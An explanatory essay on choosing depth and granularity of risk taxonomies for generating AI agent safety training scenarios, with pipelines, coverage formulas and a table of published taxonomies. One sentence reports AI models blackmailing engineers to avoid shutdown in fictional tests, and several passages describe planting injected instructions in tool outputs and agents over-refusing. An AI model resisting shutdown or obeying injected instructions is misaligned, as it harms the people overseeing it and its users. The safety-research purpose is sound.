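# How Deep and How Fine a Risk Taxonomy Should Be for Generating AI Agent Safety Scenarios

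## From a list of risks to training scenarios

A risk taxonomy for AI agents is a tree of the ways an agent can fail or do harm, with broad areas such as privacy or finance at the top and specific cases at the bottom. To produce training data from the tree, developers pick a category, have a language model write a scenario in which that kind of failure could happen, and train an agent to handle the scenario well. The builder has to choose how finely to divide the tree. If it stops at "privacy", the model that writes the scenarios gets very little guidance. If every category describes one kind of mistake in one kind of program, there may be only a handful of different scenarios to write per category.

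### Agents and their training data

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and given a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives memory, a computer interface and web browsers as examples of such tools. Unlike a chatbot that answers one question, an agent works in a loop. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), it observes its environment, keeps track of the state of the task, decides on a step, acts, and adjusts to the result. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (2026), the US standards agency NIST lists uses that include writing and debugging code, managing email and calendars, and shopping.

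An agent's mistakes are actions, so a coding agent that misreads "clean the folder" may delete the folder, whereas a chatbot would only write a useless paragraph. OpenAI's system card for the coding agent GPT-5.3-Codex gives this instruction as an example of one that can hide destructive commands. To address the problem, OpenAI trained the agent with a simulated user who made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and rewarded the agent if it did not undo them. This is a small safety training scenario, with an instruction, an environment containing something the agent could damage, a tempting wrong action, and a rule for telling whether the agent took it.

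Developers could in principle collect such situations from real use, but real examples are scarce, and many of them sit in private inboxes. *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (Davidson, Seguin and colleagues, 2026) adds that writing data by hand is slow, expensive and prone to error, and that a developer who depends on real-world data can fix a rare failure only after it has happened to somebody. There are also failures nobody would want to stage for real. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional dilemmas in which AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. A generated scenario can be entirely fictional. For example, the pipeline in *JANUS* (2026) simulates the agent's whole run, including what the tools return, without executing any real tool.

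A language model given an open-ended request tends to return to the same few ideas. Davidson and colleagues describe random sampling as clustering around the typical cases of a domain and missing the edge cases. A taxonomy is meant to break up these clusters by replacing one open request with many narrower ones.

### The tree and the pipeline

Davidson and colleagues use cats as an example. "Cat type" divides into domestic cats and others, domestic cats into shorthairs and others, and shorthairs into breeds such as the British shorthair. A category with no children is a leaf. Depth is the number of levels between the top of the tree and a leaf, and branching is the number of children each category has. Together they determine granularity, which is how narrow the leaves are. A tree can reach a hundred leaves through two levels of ten children each or through one level of a hundred, and the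 leaves might be exactly the same. Branches can also stop at different depths, so a builder might divide privacy four times and physical safety twice.

Many builders combine entries from more than one list. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) pairs ten risk categories, such as data privacy and financial harm, with six patterns that describe where in the agent's work the failure arises, such as in the choice of a tool or in the values the agent passes to it. A cell is one combination of entries, or one leaf if there is only one list. Ten categories and six patterns make 60 cells. Each pattern has between four and six subtypes, 30 in all, so replacing the patterns with their subtypes increases the number of cells from 60 to 300.

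To build a risky scenario, the same system draws a risk category and a pattern subtype (one cell of the grid), selects relevant tools from a stock of 805, and puts all of this into a prompt for GPT-5.1. The model must return a short, natural user request, the tools the agent may use, the initial contents of the environment (files, data, settings) and a note for the evaluator. The harm can come from the request, but also from a file, a tool that does something destructive, or the text that a tool returns. Occasionally the system leaves the risk category blank and has the model work out what harm the pattern would lead to, so that the grid does not fix everything in advance.

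The next step is to check the generated scenarios. *AgentDoG* (2026), a project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, first uses simple rules to remove runs with malformed tool calls or missing steps. It then uses rules and a language model to test whether the content fits the category that the pipeline sampled. For example, a scenario fails if the category was "malicious instructions in a tool's output" but the instructions appear in the user's message. This second check matters for taxonomy depth because a narrow category is of little use if the scenarios written for it end up showing a more familiar risk.

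The builder then has to supply the desired behaviour, and one common way is to write it out. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) starts from a harmless run, plants a risk in the request, the tool description, the tool call or the tool's reply, and has a language model write a safe decision that refuses the planted part and still finishes the legitimate part where possible. The agent learns by imitating these runs. The other common way is to write a scoring rule and let the agent find the behaviour by trial and error. Loye and colleagues generate a checklist for each scenario (the agent must call this tool, must not pass that value, must refuse), have the agent attempt the scenario eight times, and use reinforcement learning to make the better-scoring attempts more likely.

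Their score is a weighted average of safe tool use, safe arguments, a safe reply and helpfulness, with weights that depend on the type of scenario. Helpfulness has zero weight for harmful requests, but the same weight as safe tool use for what they call sensitive data, where the request is legitimate but a mistake could hurt someone.

Both pipelines also include harmless tasks, because an agent trained only on harmful ones can learn to refuse everything. The most instructive harmless tasks are often benign counterparts, which resemble a harmful scenario in topic and wording. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which trains a filter for user prompts, pairs requests for help with arson with fire investigators' questions about accelerants.

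### One branch, four levels

Take privacy. The branch below, with all its scenarios, is an illustration and not the output of any real generator.

1. *Privacy harm.* A user asks the agent to find the home address of a former partner who has cut off contact. When the builder asks for more, the generator plausibly offers a user who wants a celebrity's phone number, and then one who wants to follow a colleague's movements.
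2. *Disclosure of personal data.* A caller who claims to be a customer's husband asks a customer-service agent for her account details. In the next scenario a supposed recruiter asks a personnel agent for a list of salaries.
3. *Disclosure by an agent with email and file access.* A user asks the agent to send a contractor the floor plan from a project folder. The folder also holds a payroll spreadsheet, and the quickest tool call shares the whole folder.
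4. *Forwarding a whole thread when the user asked for one attachment.* A user writes, "Send Priya the signed lease from Tom's email." Further down the thread Tom explains that he is moving because of an illness, and gives his bank details. The forward button sends everything. Saving the lease and attaching it to a new message takes two more steps.

The kind of risk changes between the second level and the third, along with the amount of detail. In the upper two levels, someone asks for information they should not have, and the agent should mostly refuse. In the lower two, the request is innocent but the convenient way of carrying it out is dangerous, and refusing to send the lease would itself be a failure. Scenarios from the deeper categories in this branch therefore need to teach a different lesson, closer to the sensitive type in the scheme of Loye and colleagues than to the harmful type.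 A generator given only "privacy harm" could have written the lease scenario too, since it is a privacy harm, but how often it would do so needs to be tested.

This mistake is plausible. *ToolMinimize* (2026) deals with agents that put more personal data into their tool calls than the task needs. In one of the simulated office tasks in *ClawsBench* (2026), an agent reported that it had "shared the entire folder with both Sarah and Raj". In another, agents made a related mistake when they removed the budget figures from a confidential email but sent the rest to people outside the organisation.

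That neighbouring mistake also shows how categories at the fourth level can overlap, meaning that they produce or admit the same scenarios. Suppose the tree has a leaf for sending confidential material to outsiders, and Priya works for another firm. The lease scenario then belongs to both that leaf and its original one. Narrow siblings are likely to overlap often, because a single careless action can be wrong in several ways. A further leaf, "sharing a whole folder when the user asked for one file", would be formally distinct but teach nearly the same thing with a different tool. Even within the original leaf, the generator may run short of ideas and eventually change only the details, replacing the lease with an invoice or the illness with a divorce.

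### Generating, annotating and predicting

A category like "forwarding a whole thread" can serve as a generation category, an annotation label or an output label, and how fine it should be may depend on which use it serves. A generation category goes into the prompt of the model that writes scenarios. A person or a model attaches an annotation label to a finished scenario, for example to count what a dataset contains. An output label is one that the trained model must predict.

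Output labels matter mainly for guard models, separate models that judge whether a prompt, a reply or an agent's run is safe. The agent in the lease scenario only has to send the right file and doesn't need to name the leaf.

Some projects use one set of categories throughout. *AgentDoG* samples from its taxonomy to generate runs and trains a guard model to predict the same categories. In *ATBench* (2026), its companion test set, annotators give each unsafe run one primary label for the source of the risk, one for the way the agent failed and one for the harm. But the level of detail can differ between generation, prediction and evaluation. *HaloGuard 1.0* generates from 2,940 subcategories, the most in a published range that starts at around ten, while its model learns to emit one of only 75 labels, which an application can reduce to safe or unsafe. The subcategories, which it calls "construction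 labels", determine what data to generate and are never shown to users.

The uses should be kept apart because overlap between categories does more harm in some than in others. In the example of the lease that goes to an outsider, overlap does little harm to generation, where the dataset may end up with two similar scenarios instead of two different ones. An annotator who must choose a single label has to choose almost arbitrarily, and a colleague may choose differently. A guard model that has to predict the label is then trained on those choices, with different correct answers for nearly identical runs. A builder could therefore reasonably generate at the fourth level, annotate at the second, and have the guard model predict nothing finer than "privacy", or no category at all.

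### Too broad and too narrow

The case for fine generation categories is that broad ones produce generic scenarios. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a collapse in which a coarse instruction yields a few prototypical examples, and argues that subcategories force the generator to cover the rest of the category. *AgentDoG* similarly contrasts "covering a few typical cases" with generating deliberately for each class. In the privacy branch, broad categories would produce many scenarios about stalkers and hardly any about careless forwarding.

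Narrow categories fail in the opposite way. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists three dangers of its own approach: cells with too few examples, boundaries that shift from one category to the next, and noisy labels. To address the first, it sets a target count for every subcategory and adds examples to the thin ones. For the second, it notes the legitimate uses that people could most easily confuse with each harm. For the third, it labels examples only as safe or unsafe and checks the labels with a judge model. This gives up fine labels but still uses fine categories to generate the examples.

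Davidson and colleagues raise another problem, which more examples per cell cannot fix. When a model expands a category, it may omit a subcategory and, with it, everything that would have come under that subcategory. For example, if the model omits agents with access to email when it divides "disclosure of personal data", expanding the other branches carefully will not produce the lease scenario. Generating scenarios directly from the broad category could still produce it.

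These arguments are based on how a taxonomy is designed, and they can be tested with different kinds of evidence. Anyone with a taxonomy tree and a scenario budget can calculate how many scenarios each leaf will get, which partly settles the worry about thin cells. Published datasets show how many the leaves got in practice. Testing whether broad categories lead to stock scenarios requires an experiment in which the same model writes the same number of scenarios from categories at different depths and researchers measure how much the scenarios differ. Labelling studies, in which people or models sort finished scenarios into categories, reveal overlap when the labellers disagree.

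Only a training experiment directly tests whether the trained agent is any safer. The cleanest version would train two agents on data that differ only in the depth of the generation categories and compare them on tasks that neither has seen. Variety in the scenarios and agreement between annotators are both poor substitutes for that test. A thousand versions of the lease scenario, each with its own names, files and secrets, could look varied on a measure of wording, but an agent might learn nothing from the last nine hundred. Training on both "whole thread" and "whole folder" cases could make the agent more careful with each, even if annotators struggle to tell the two apart in mixed cases.

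## What counting arguments predict about depth

A taxonomy with d levels and b children per category has b^d leaves. With ten children per category, that makes 10 leaves at one level, 100 at two, 1,000 at three and 10,000 at four. A set of 6,000 scenarios therefore averages 60 per leaf at two levels and six at three. At four levels, at least 4,000 leaves have no scenarios.

The formula assumes that every branch goes equally deep, which produces the most leaves for a given maximum depth. Suppose each category has five children, and the builder divides privacy down to the fourth level but stops at the second in the other four areas. Privacy then has 125 leaves and the other areas have 20 in total. The taxonomy has 145 leaves instead of the 625 it would have with four levels everywhere, so the average leaf gets 41 scenarios instead of fewer than ten.

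Crossing lists multiplies cells in the same way, even when each list is short. *ATBench* has 8 sources of risk, 14 ways for the agent to fail and 10 kinds of harm, which gives 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 possible cells. Its 497 unsafe runs fall into one cell each, so they can cover at most 44% of the grid. But the same runs average 62 per source, 36 per type of failure and 50 per kind of harm, and even the largest pair of lists (14 × 10) averages between three and four runs per combination. Adding a third list therefore requires few extra runs if a builder only wants every pair of entries to appear together somewhere, but many more if the builder wants every triple.

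Davidson and colleagues give a rule relating dataset size to coverage for Simula, their system for generating data from several crossed trees. Let N be the number of data points and V the number of distinct combinations. If N is smaller than V, the data can cover at most N/V of the combinations, so 100 points can cover at most half of 200 combinations. If N is larger, every combination can have N/V points, so 800 points allow four for each of the 200. V can exclude combinations that make no sense. Simula has a model decide which trees to sample together, which avoids combinations such as horror novels for toddlers.

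These figures are upper limits. A pipeline that picks cells at random, with repeats, covers on average a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/V)^N of the cells. In the same example, 100 random picks would cover about 39% of the 200 cells, and 800 picks would still leave three or four empty. Shuffling the list of cells and working through it in order avoids this loss without requiring more picks.

### Branches that go missing

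When a language model writes the tree, its omissions compound at each level. Suppose that each time the model expands a category, it finds a share r of the children that a complete tree would have. A leaf gets into the tree only if the model finds the leaf and every category above it, so a tree with d levels contains a share r^d of the true leaves. If r is 0.9, that share is 0.81 after two levels and about 0.66 after four. If r is 0.8, it is about 0.41 after four.

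Omitting a category near the top of the tree loses more leaves than omitting one near the bottom. In a four-level tree with ten children per category, a missing top-level category removes 1,000 leaves, while a missing bottom-level category removes one. The first two levels contain only 110 names, so a person can read them all. If a specialist fills every gap in those two levels and the model finds 90% of the children of each category below them, the tree includes 81% of the leaves it should, compared with 66% if the model generates all four levels at that rate.

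Davidson and colleagues measured something close to r. They had a model build trees on six subjects for which expert trees already existed. A model then judged whether each sound category in the expert tree had an equivalent in the generated tree. The share that did, which they call "completeness", averaged 0.78 for three conceptual trees (risks of language models, harmful online content and logical fallacies) and 0.74 for three trees grounded in natural science (animal classes, chemical elements and minerals). When the model expanded the trees without Simula's extra steps, the scores were 0.50 and 0.52.

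For each category, Simula asks the model for children several times, showing it the category's ancestors and siblings, and pools the answers. The model then critiques the pooled list and adds, removes, merges or edits entries. Optionally, it also writes a plan for the next level to keep the level of detail similar across branches. Pooling should help a good deal if the requests are independent. If one request has a 50% chance of finding a given child, three have an 87.5% chance of finding it at least once. But requests to the same model are unlikely to be that independent, and pooling can't add a risk that the model never generates.

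Completeness counts categories at every level of the expert tree, so the 0.78 score already includes losses from several rounds of expansion and is too low to use as r in the formula. If the score came from a tree with two levels and ten children per category, r would be about 0.88, and a four-level tree built at that rate would keep roughly 0.6 of its leaves. Treating 0.78 as the rate for a single level would give 0.37, a large underestimate.

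Scores also vary widely around the averages, from 0.993 for the chemical elements to 0.458 for animal classes. The two subjects closest to agent safety scored reasonably well, with 0.867 for the risks of language models and 0.749 for harmful online content. Davidson and colleagues note that the model that judged the trees came from the same family as the one that wrote them, so these scores may be somewhat generous.

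The expert trees are not complete either. For the conceptual subjects, the generated trees had almost as many relevant new categories as the expert trees had in total (a ratio of 0.94, though only 0.27 for the risks of language models). Davidson and colleagues are not very worried about overly large trees, since a builder can cut back the depth. That seems right for excess categories, but cutting doesn't supply missing ones, and a builder who sees a large, detailed tree may be less inclined to look for them.

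Even if a taxonomy is missing a leaf, scenarios that belong there can still turn up under the parent category or a neighbour. The versions of Simula that use the full tree allow this because they sample categories from all levels. A pipeline that prompts only with leaves can't draw on the parent, so it relies on a close neighbour to produce those scenarios.

### Counting distinct scenarios

A hundred scenarios for one leaf are not much use if they are all the same. To see how repetition matters, suppose the generator can write m equally likely types of scenario for a given leaf, where each type is a situation with its own lesson. Swapping a lease for an invoice does not make a new type. After n scenarios, the chance that a given type has not yet appeared is (1 − 1/m)^n, so the leaf has produced m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)^n) types on average.

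With L leaves and a budget of N, each leaf gets N/L scenarios. Some types will turn up in more than one leaf. Let s be the share that remains after counting each of those only once. Then

distinct scenarios = s × L × m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)^(N/L))

Dividing the tree further raises L. It should also lower m, because a narrower category covers fewer situations, and lower s, because narrow sibling categories overlap. The table applies the formula to a budget of 6,000 scenarios, using invented values for m and s.

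| Leaves (L) | Scenarios per leaf | Types per leaf (m) | Share left after removing duplicates (s) | Distinct scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 40 | 1 | 400 |
| 60 | 100 | 30 | 0.95 | 1,650 |
| 600 | 10 | 15 | 0.8 | 3,590 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 8 | 0.4 | 2,400 |

With ten leaves, the generator soon runs out of distinct scenarios, and about 5,600 of the 6,000 it produces are repeats. With 6,000 leaves, it never repeats a scenario within a leaf, but more than half of its scenarios duplicate one in another leaf. The best of the four trees has a number of leaves between these two extremes.

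Other inputs could move the peak, so the exact figure of 600 means little. The table below shows which inputs have to change, and by how much, for a different tree to do best. Each row changes one thing and keeps the rest as in the first table.

| Change | 10 leaves | 60 leaves | 600 leaves | 6,000 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,650 | 3,590 | 2,400 |
| Budget of 600 | 310 | 490 | 480 | 240 |
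| Budget of 60,000 | 400 | 1,710 | 7,190 | 14,150 |
| Twice as many types in every leaf | 800 | 2,780 | 4,140 | 2,400 |
| Half as many types in every leaf | 200 | 850 | 2,740 | 2,400 |
| s of 0.7 at 6,000 leaves | 400 | 1,650 | 3,590 | 4,200 |
| A fifth of the types get four fifths of the scenarios | 390 | 1,120 | 2,270 | 2,400 |

The budget matters a great deal. With 600 scenarios, the trees with 60 and 600 leaves are practically tied, and the deepest tree wastes most of its leaves. With 60,000, the deepest tree wins easily. It draws level with the 600-leaf tree at a budget of about 18,000. Two builders with the same generator and the same risks could therefore both be right to choose different depths. (These rows hold s fixed. In reality a larger budget would probably uncover more duplicates, so the advantage of the deepest tree at 60,000 is likely to be smaller than it looks.)

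Overlap matters about as much. The deepest tree overtakes the 600-leaf tree when s rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.6 is almost as plausible as 0.4. Anyone who argues for or against very fine categories is implicitly guessing the value of s.

Doubling or halving the number of types in every leaf doesn't move the peak. At 6,000 leaves the number of types has no effect, because a leaf with only one scenario can't contain repeats. It matters more in the broad categories. If each leaf of the 60-leaf tree had 100 types instead of 30, that tree would give about 3,610 distinct scenarios, slightly more than any other tree. The ten-leaf tree would need around 530 types per leaf to do as well.

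The case for dividing further depends partly on how much the generator repeats itself when the category is broad, and builders can reduce this repetition without changing the tree. Simula first turns each combination of categories into a more specific written instruction. Davidson and colleagues warn that, as N/V grows, instructions written independently for the same combination become more alike. To counter this, they have the model write several at once and keep only some of them. For very large ratios, they have it write them one after another with its earlier attempts in view. If this works, it raises m most where the leaves are broad, so a shallower tree becomes good enough. Davidson and colleagues tested whether deeper categories still add variety after such steps.

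The last row of the table drops the assumption that all types are equally likely, which is surely false for a language model. If a fifth of the types account for four fifths of the scenarios, the trees with 60 and 600 leaves both lose about a third of their distinct scenarios, and the deepest tree comes out slightly ahead. This is the familiar argument for fine categories, that they stop the generator from returning to the types it produces most often. But neighbouring leaves may well share the same most frequent types, and then s would fall too and the deepest tree would no longer come out ahead.

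This count of distinct scenarios need not fall when branches are missing, because the budget goes to the leaves that exist. One can read the four trees as having one, two, three and four levels, with ten, six, ten and ten children per node at successive levels. If each expansion finds 0.9 of the true children, the 600-leaf tree has about 0.73 of the leaves that belong at its level, and the 6,000-leaf tree has about 0.66. The model also gives every type the same value, so ten harmless variations on a calendar mistake outweigh one scenario in which the agent wipes a disk.

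### The comparison with survey sampling

Survey statisticians have long faced a similar choice in stratified sampling, where they divide a population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, sample each group separately and combine the results, weighted by group size. Cochran (1977) explains in *Sampling Techniques* that stratifying makes an estimate more precise when the members of each stratum resemble one another, because only the variation within strata contributes to the error.

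Cochran gives the example of estimating the total population of 64 large American cities from a sample of 24. The true total in 1930 was 19.6 million. A simple random sample gives a standard error of about 2.4 million. Separating the 16 largest cities from the rest and drawing 12 cities from each of the two strata reduces it to about 1.0 million. Two strata are enough for this gain, partly because the design samples more heavily from the largest cities, whose populations vary most.

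Further strata usually add much less, for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose the variable that defines the strata has a correlation of ρ with the quantity of interest, that its values are evenly spread, and that the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. Cutting the variable into L equal strata divides the explained part of the variance, ρ², by L² and leaves the rest alone. Compared with no strata, the variance of the estimate is then

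ρ²/L² + (1 − ρ²)

For a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 0.39 with two strata, 0.21 with six and 0.20 with ten. Adding more strata can never bring it below 0.19, because the strata carry no information about the remaining scatter.

Sweet and Sigman, in *Evaluation of Model-Assisted Procedures for Stratifying Skewed Populations Using Auxiliary Data*, a US Census Bureau study, report Cochran's rule of thumb that more than six strata add very little unless the correlation exceeds 0.95. They tested the rule on simulated populations by calculating the sample size needed for a fixed precision of 1%. With a correlation of about 0.9 and even scatter, they needed 3,110 units with five strata, 3,063 with ten and 3,048 with fifteen, much as the rule predicts. When the scatter grew with the size of the unit, they needed 2,802, 2,370 and 2,273, so going from five strata to ten was clearly worthwhile.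 With a correlation of 0.998, the sample shrank from 811 units with five strata to 441 with ten and 350 with fifteen.

Strata also have to differ enough in the quantity being estimated. Junker (2012), in *Stratified Sampling Examples*, uses three urns of 100 balls and estimates the overall share of yellow balls from a sample of 30. If the urns are 10%, 20% and 30% yellow, drawing ten balls from each is no real improvement on drawing 30 from the combined urns, and is marginally worse by Junker's calculation. If they are 10%, 50% and 90% yellow, drawing ten from each reduces the variance to about 62% of that from the combined urns. A risk taxonomy can have the same weakness if its leaves have different names but contain much the same scenarios.

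Training data may need more than half a dozen risk categories, even if that many strata are enough for a survey, because the two cases differ in several ways. A survey estimates one number, and a small stratum hardly affects it, so a statistician can sample that stratum thinly and lose almost no precision. For an agent that handles people's files and money, a rare situation may be the one that matters most, and good behaviour in common situations does not cancel out a disaster in a rare one.

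Strata also divide a population that already exists, so moving a city to another stratum doesn't change its inhabitants. A generation category changes what the generator writes, so a new leaf can add scenarios that would otherwise not exist, and the survey formula doesn't account for this. A survey can also sample one stratum heavily and correct for it afterwards with weights, but ordinary training makes no such correction.

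These differences mostly suggest that the survey result understates the value of fine categories for training. An important counterpoint is that agents can generalise. If practice with email threads also makes an agent careful with shared folders, it may not need separate scenarios for both. Neither the survey formula nor the count of distinct scenarios includes this transfer, and no one can work out its size by counting.

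The survey result does apply fairly directly when a builder tests an agent with the taxonomy to estimate how often it fails overall. The failure rate is an average, and a few broad strata that separate easy situations from hard ones will probably give most of the available precision. Very fine strata can make the error harder to estimate. Cochran notes that the usual estimate of the error needs at least two units from every stratum, so with one scenario for each of 6,000 leaves, a builder could calculate a failure rate but not, by the standard formula, a margin of error.

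## How fine published safety taxonomies are, and how full their categories are

Published safety taxonomies range from 13 leaves to almost 3,000, and the average number of examples per leaf ranges from ten to more than 27,000. Across these datasets, the average doesn't fall as the number of leaves rises, because several of the teams that divide risks most finely also generate far more data. It would fall if the total number of examples were fixed.

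Some of the taxonomies organise tests. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains requests that a chatbot should arguably refuse, ten for each of 44 topics. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a monitor that watches an agent step by step can stop it before the harm becomes irreversible, and whether it names the right kind of risk.

The largest taxonomies organise training data for guard models. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a security team at Ant Group, covers attacks on agents, such as prompt injection and requests that trigger runaway computation. In *Opir*, Stepanov and Smechov (2026) train small, fast classifiers for prompts and replies. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train guards that judge images as well as text, using a taxonomy partly derived from the earlier benchmark SALAD-Bench.

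| Taxonomy | Levels | Leaves | Examples | Average per leaf | What the categories are for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTABench, Sun and colleagues | 2 (5, 13) | 13 | 1,139 agent runs | 88 | Labelling runs and testing monitors |
| SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues | 2 (4, 44) | 44 | 440 requests | 10 | Balancing a test of refusals |
| SafeAtlas-VL, Wang and colleagues | 2 (15, 55) | 55 | 1,503,284 instances | 27,332 | 55 for finding images, 15 as labels |
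| *ATBench* | Three lists | 8, 14 and 10 | 497 unsafe runs | 62, 36 and 50 | Generating runs and diagnosing them |
| RUBAS, Loye and colleagues | Two lists | 10 risks × 6 patterns (30 subtypes) | 2,235 risky scenarios | 37 per cell, or 7 with subtypes | Generating scenarios |
| *SingGuard-NSFA*, queries only | 3 (5, 24, 160) | 160 | 426,730 risky queries | 2,667 | 160 for generation, 5 as labels |
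| Opir, Stepanov and Smechov | 3 (16, 126, 854) | 854 | 426,356 English examples | 499 | Generating prompts and labelling them |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 3 (46, 490, 2,940) | 2,940 | 1,259,451 prompts | 428 | 2,940 for generation, 75 as labels |

AgentDoG uses the same three lists as ATBench.

The three datasets of agent scenarios are much smaller than the datasets of prompts and images. An agent scenario needs tools, an environment and often a scoring rule, whereas a training example for a prompt filter can be one line of text. Loye and colleagues trained their agents on 2,353 scenarios, including 118 harmless ones. If these were spread over a tree as fine as HaloGuard's, there would be less than one scenario per leaf on average. A builder of agent scenarios therefore can't copy the depth of the best-known prompt datasets, at least not without a similar budget.

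### What the averages count

What counts as an "example" differs in almost every row. The SingGuard pipeline translates each English query into Chinese and one other language, so one query can produce up to three records, and roughly 900 risky English queries per variant is a fairer figure than 2,667. SafeAtlas-VL has about 1.5 million instances but only 746,895 distinct images, because the same image can appear alone, with a user's request, and with a request and a reply.

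Xie and colleagues also rewrite each of their 440 requests in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings, ciphers and other languages. Including them would raise the average from 10 to 210 requests per category, but the rewrites add nothing new for a model to refuse.

For Opir, a language model wrote 30 unsafe prompts for each category in the tree. The other training data includes harder rewrites of those prompts, harmless contrast examples, generated replies and parts of two existing datasets. The average of 499 is therefore a poor measure of how many situations the model came up with for each leaf.

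Generating the same number of prompts for every leaf can still favour some risks heavily. Opir divides biological, medical and environmental harm into 177 leaves, and self-harm and suicide into 30. At 30 prompts per leaf, the first area gets 5,310 prompts and the second gets 900. This almost sixfold difference comes from how finely Opir divides each area, even if nobody decided that the first deserves more attention.

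The divisions may also reflect the authors' habits more than the risks. Five of Opir's top-level categories, including child safety, sexual content and bias, each have exactly five middle categories and 30 leaves. Opir, SingGuard-NSFA and HaloGuard 1.0 all average between six and seven leaves per middle category. Harms are unlikely to divide so evenly, so some leaves are probably much broader than others. A leaf count is therefore only a rough measure of granularity.

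The averages also don't show how runs are spread across categories. Sun and colleagues took scenarios from three existing datasets on recipes, laboratory safety and tool use, removed duplicates and anything outside their taxonomy, and had a language model play out the remaining 1,725. They then labelled the runs and discarded the faulty ones. Because they did not generate runs category by category, the number in each category depends on what the source datasets happened to supply.

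### Searching finely and labelling coarsely

Most of the large guard-model projects use finer categories to build the data than to label it. The reason is clearest in SafeAtlas-VL, which uses its fine categories as search terms. Wang and colleagues began with more than 200 million photographs from the internet and a large set of generated images. For each of the 55 subcategories, language models wrote ten keyword phrases and more than 150 descriptions of concrete scenes. An image-matching model compared every image with all these texts, more than 8,480 in total. The pipeline kept an image if its best match was close enough, and labeled it with whichever of the 15 parent categories the matching text belonged to.

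Two other models then independently judged each image's safety and harm category, and the pipeline discarded images on which they disagreed. The subcategory only has to turn up images that a search for "violence" would miss. It doesn't have to label them correctly, because the later checks can catch an image that belongs under another heading.

*SingGuard-NSFA* applies the same division to text. Its pipeline prompts 74 open-source models with each of the 160 variants, which makes 11,840 prompts before any second round. A separate model then assigns each finished query to one or more of only five domains, which the guard is trained to detect.

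Opir is the exception. Its classifier reads the text together with a list of candidate labels that the user supplies, so in principle a user can ask about any label in the tree. Stepanov and Smechov let the model assign several labels to one text, so it doesn't have to choose between overlapping leaves.

### HaloGuard's 2,940 subcategories

*HaloGuard 1.0* has the finest taxonomy of the group, but not all of its 2,940 subcategories describe harms. Of its 46 top-level policy files, 29 cover harms and 17 cover ordinary topics such as programming and daily life. The harm files contain 2,416 subcategories, and some of those cover safe requests that are close to harmful ones.

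Each harmful subcategory comes with notes for the generator. Besides the easily confused legitimate uses, the notes list words that the harm shares with innocent requests (for arson, "accelerant" and "pour pattern") and the forms a prompt can take. Prompts vary in framing (direct request, role-play or hypothetical), level of detail (overview, steps or technical detail) and format (prose, list or questions and answers), which gives 27 combinations per subcategory. The pipeline uses all 27 for the gravest harms. For sensitive topics, it may use only direct requests for an overview.

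*HaloGuard 1.0* claims that broad instructions produce only a few prototypical examples, and concludes that the fineness of the taxonomy limits how complete coverage can be. That seems too strong. A leaf guarantees some examples of its kind, but the generator may produce them without one. HaloGuard's own pipeline also gets variety from other sources, including the grid of forms and real user prompts whose style the generator imitates.

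HaloGuard's more interesting argument is that a benign counterpart can be defined only when the harm is narrow. The privacy branch makes this plausible. The counterpart of "forwarding a whole thread when the user asked for one attachment" is a request to forward the whole thread, from a user who means it, but it is hard to say what the counterpart of "privacy harm" would be. The pipeline depends on this pairing so heavily that it treats a missing counterpart as a build error. Each counterpart takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as legal, historical or journalistic, and names four to six real statutes, cases, agencies or similar reference points.

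A generator can write a close harmless counterpart for an individual scenario even when its category is broad. SingGuard's generators write each risky query together with a harmless one that shares its surface features. HaloGuard also has harmless categories that belong to a whole policy, such as figurative language ("kill it in the market") for violence. Narrow leaves add a way to check that every listed kind of harm has a counterpart, which is a useful but more modest benefit.

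Some remedies for the three risks it acknowledges work better than others. Targets for each subcategory should help with cells that have few records. Upsampling repeats the records already in those cells, which gives the cells more weight in training but adds no new situations.

HaloGuard adds four risk tiers to its lists of confusable uses to make boundaries more consistent. The tiers determine how much harmless discussion to allow around a harm, from very little for chemical weapons to a good deal for drugs or fraud. They define the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, but not the one between two neighbouring harms, where narrow leaves are most likely to overlap.

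HaloGuard can tolerate that overlap because it handles label noise by relying on the safe-or-unsafe label. Its subcategories roll up into 490 categories and then into the 75 labels that the model outputs, each of which combines a verdict with a policy area. If the generator confuses two kinds of arson, the mistake disappears when the subcategories roll up into categories. If it confuses fraud with a privacy violation, the mistake can remain in the 75 labels and might send a prompt to the wrong reviewer, but the final verdict is still "unsafe".

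The average of 428 records per subcategory also falls to about 160 when only English records are counted, because translations make up 779,141 of the 1,259,451 records. Many of the English records are existing prompts with a wrapper added, such as a code block, a Base64 encoding or a role-play frame. In the pool from which the pipeline draws its final dataset, about 259,000 records have at least one such wrapper and about 623,000 have none.

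The copies do have a purpose, since a filter trained on an early version of the dataset, which translated only harmful prompts, flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". But they change how a prompt is presented, not the situation it describes. HaloGuard's pipeline treats a prompt, its counterpart, its wrapped versions and its translations as one family, and never splits a family between training and test data. The right figure to compare with other datasets would be the number of families per subcategory, which is presumably well below 160.

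Even that figure would not show whether fine leaves made the filter better. HaloGuard's models score well on public benchmarks, but they differ from their rivals in data volume, languages, base model and paired examples as well as in the number of leaves. The dataset can't rule out that 75 well-filled categories could have trained an equally good filter. The other rows of the table don't show whether finer categories helped either.

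### Gaps that broad headings hide

Fine categories can help audit a dataset even if nobody generates scenarios from them. Xie and colleagues gathered the categories of ten earlier safety datasets and split up vague ones such as "illegal activities". They then had GPT-4 sort the existing prompts into the new list. Four of the researchers read the prompts that did not fit and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one. They repeated this process until all four agreed the list needed no more changes.

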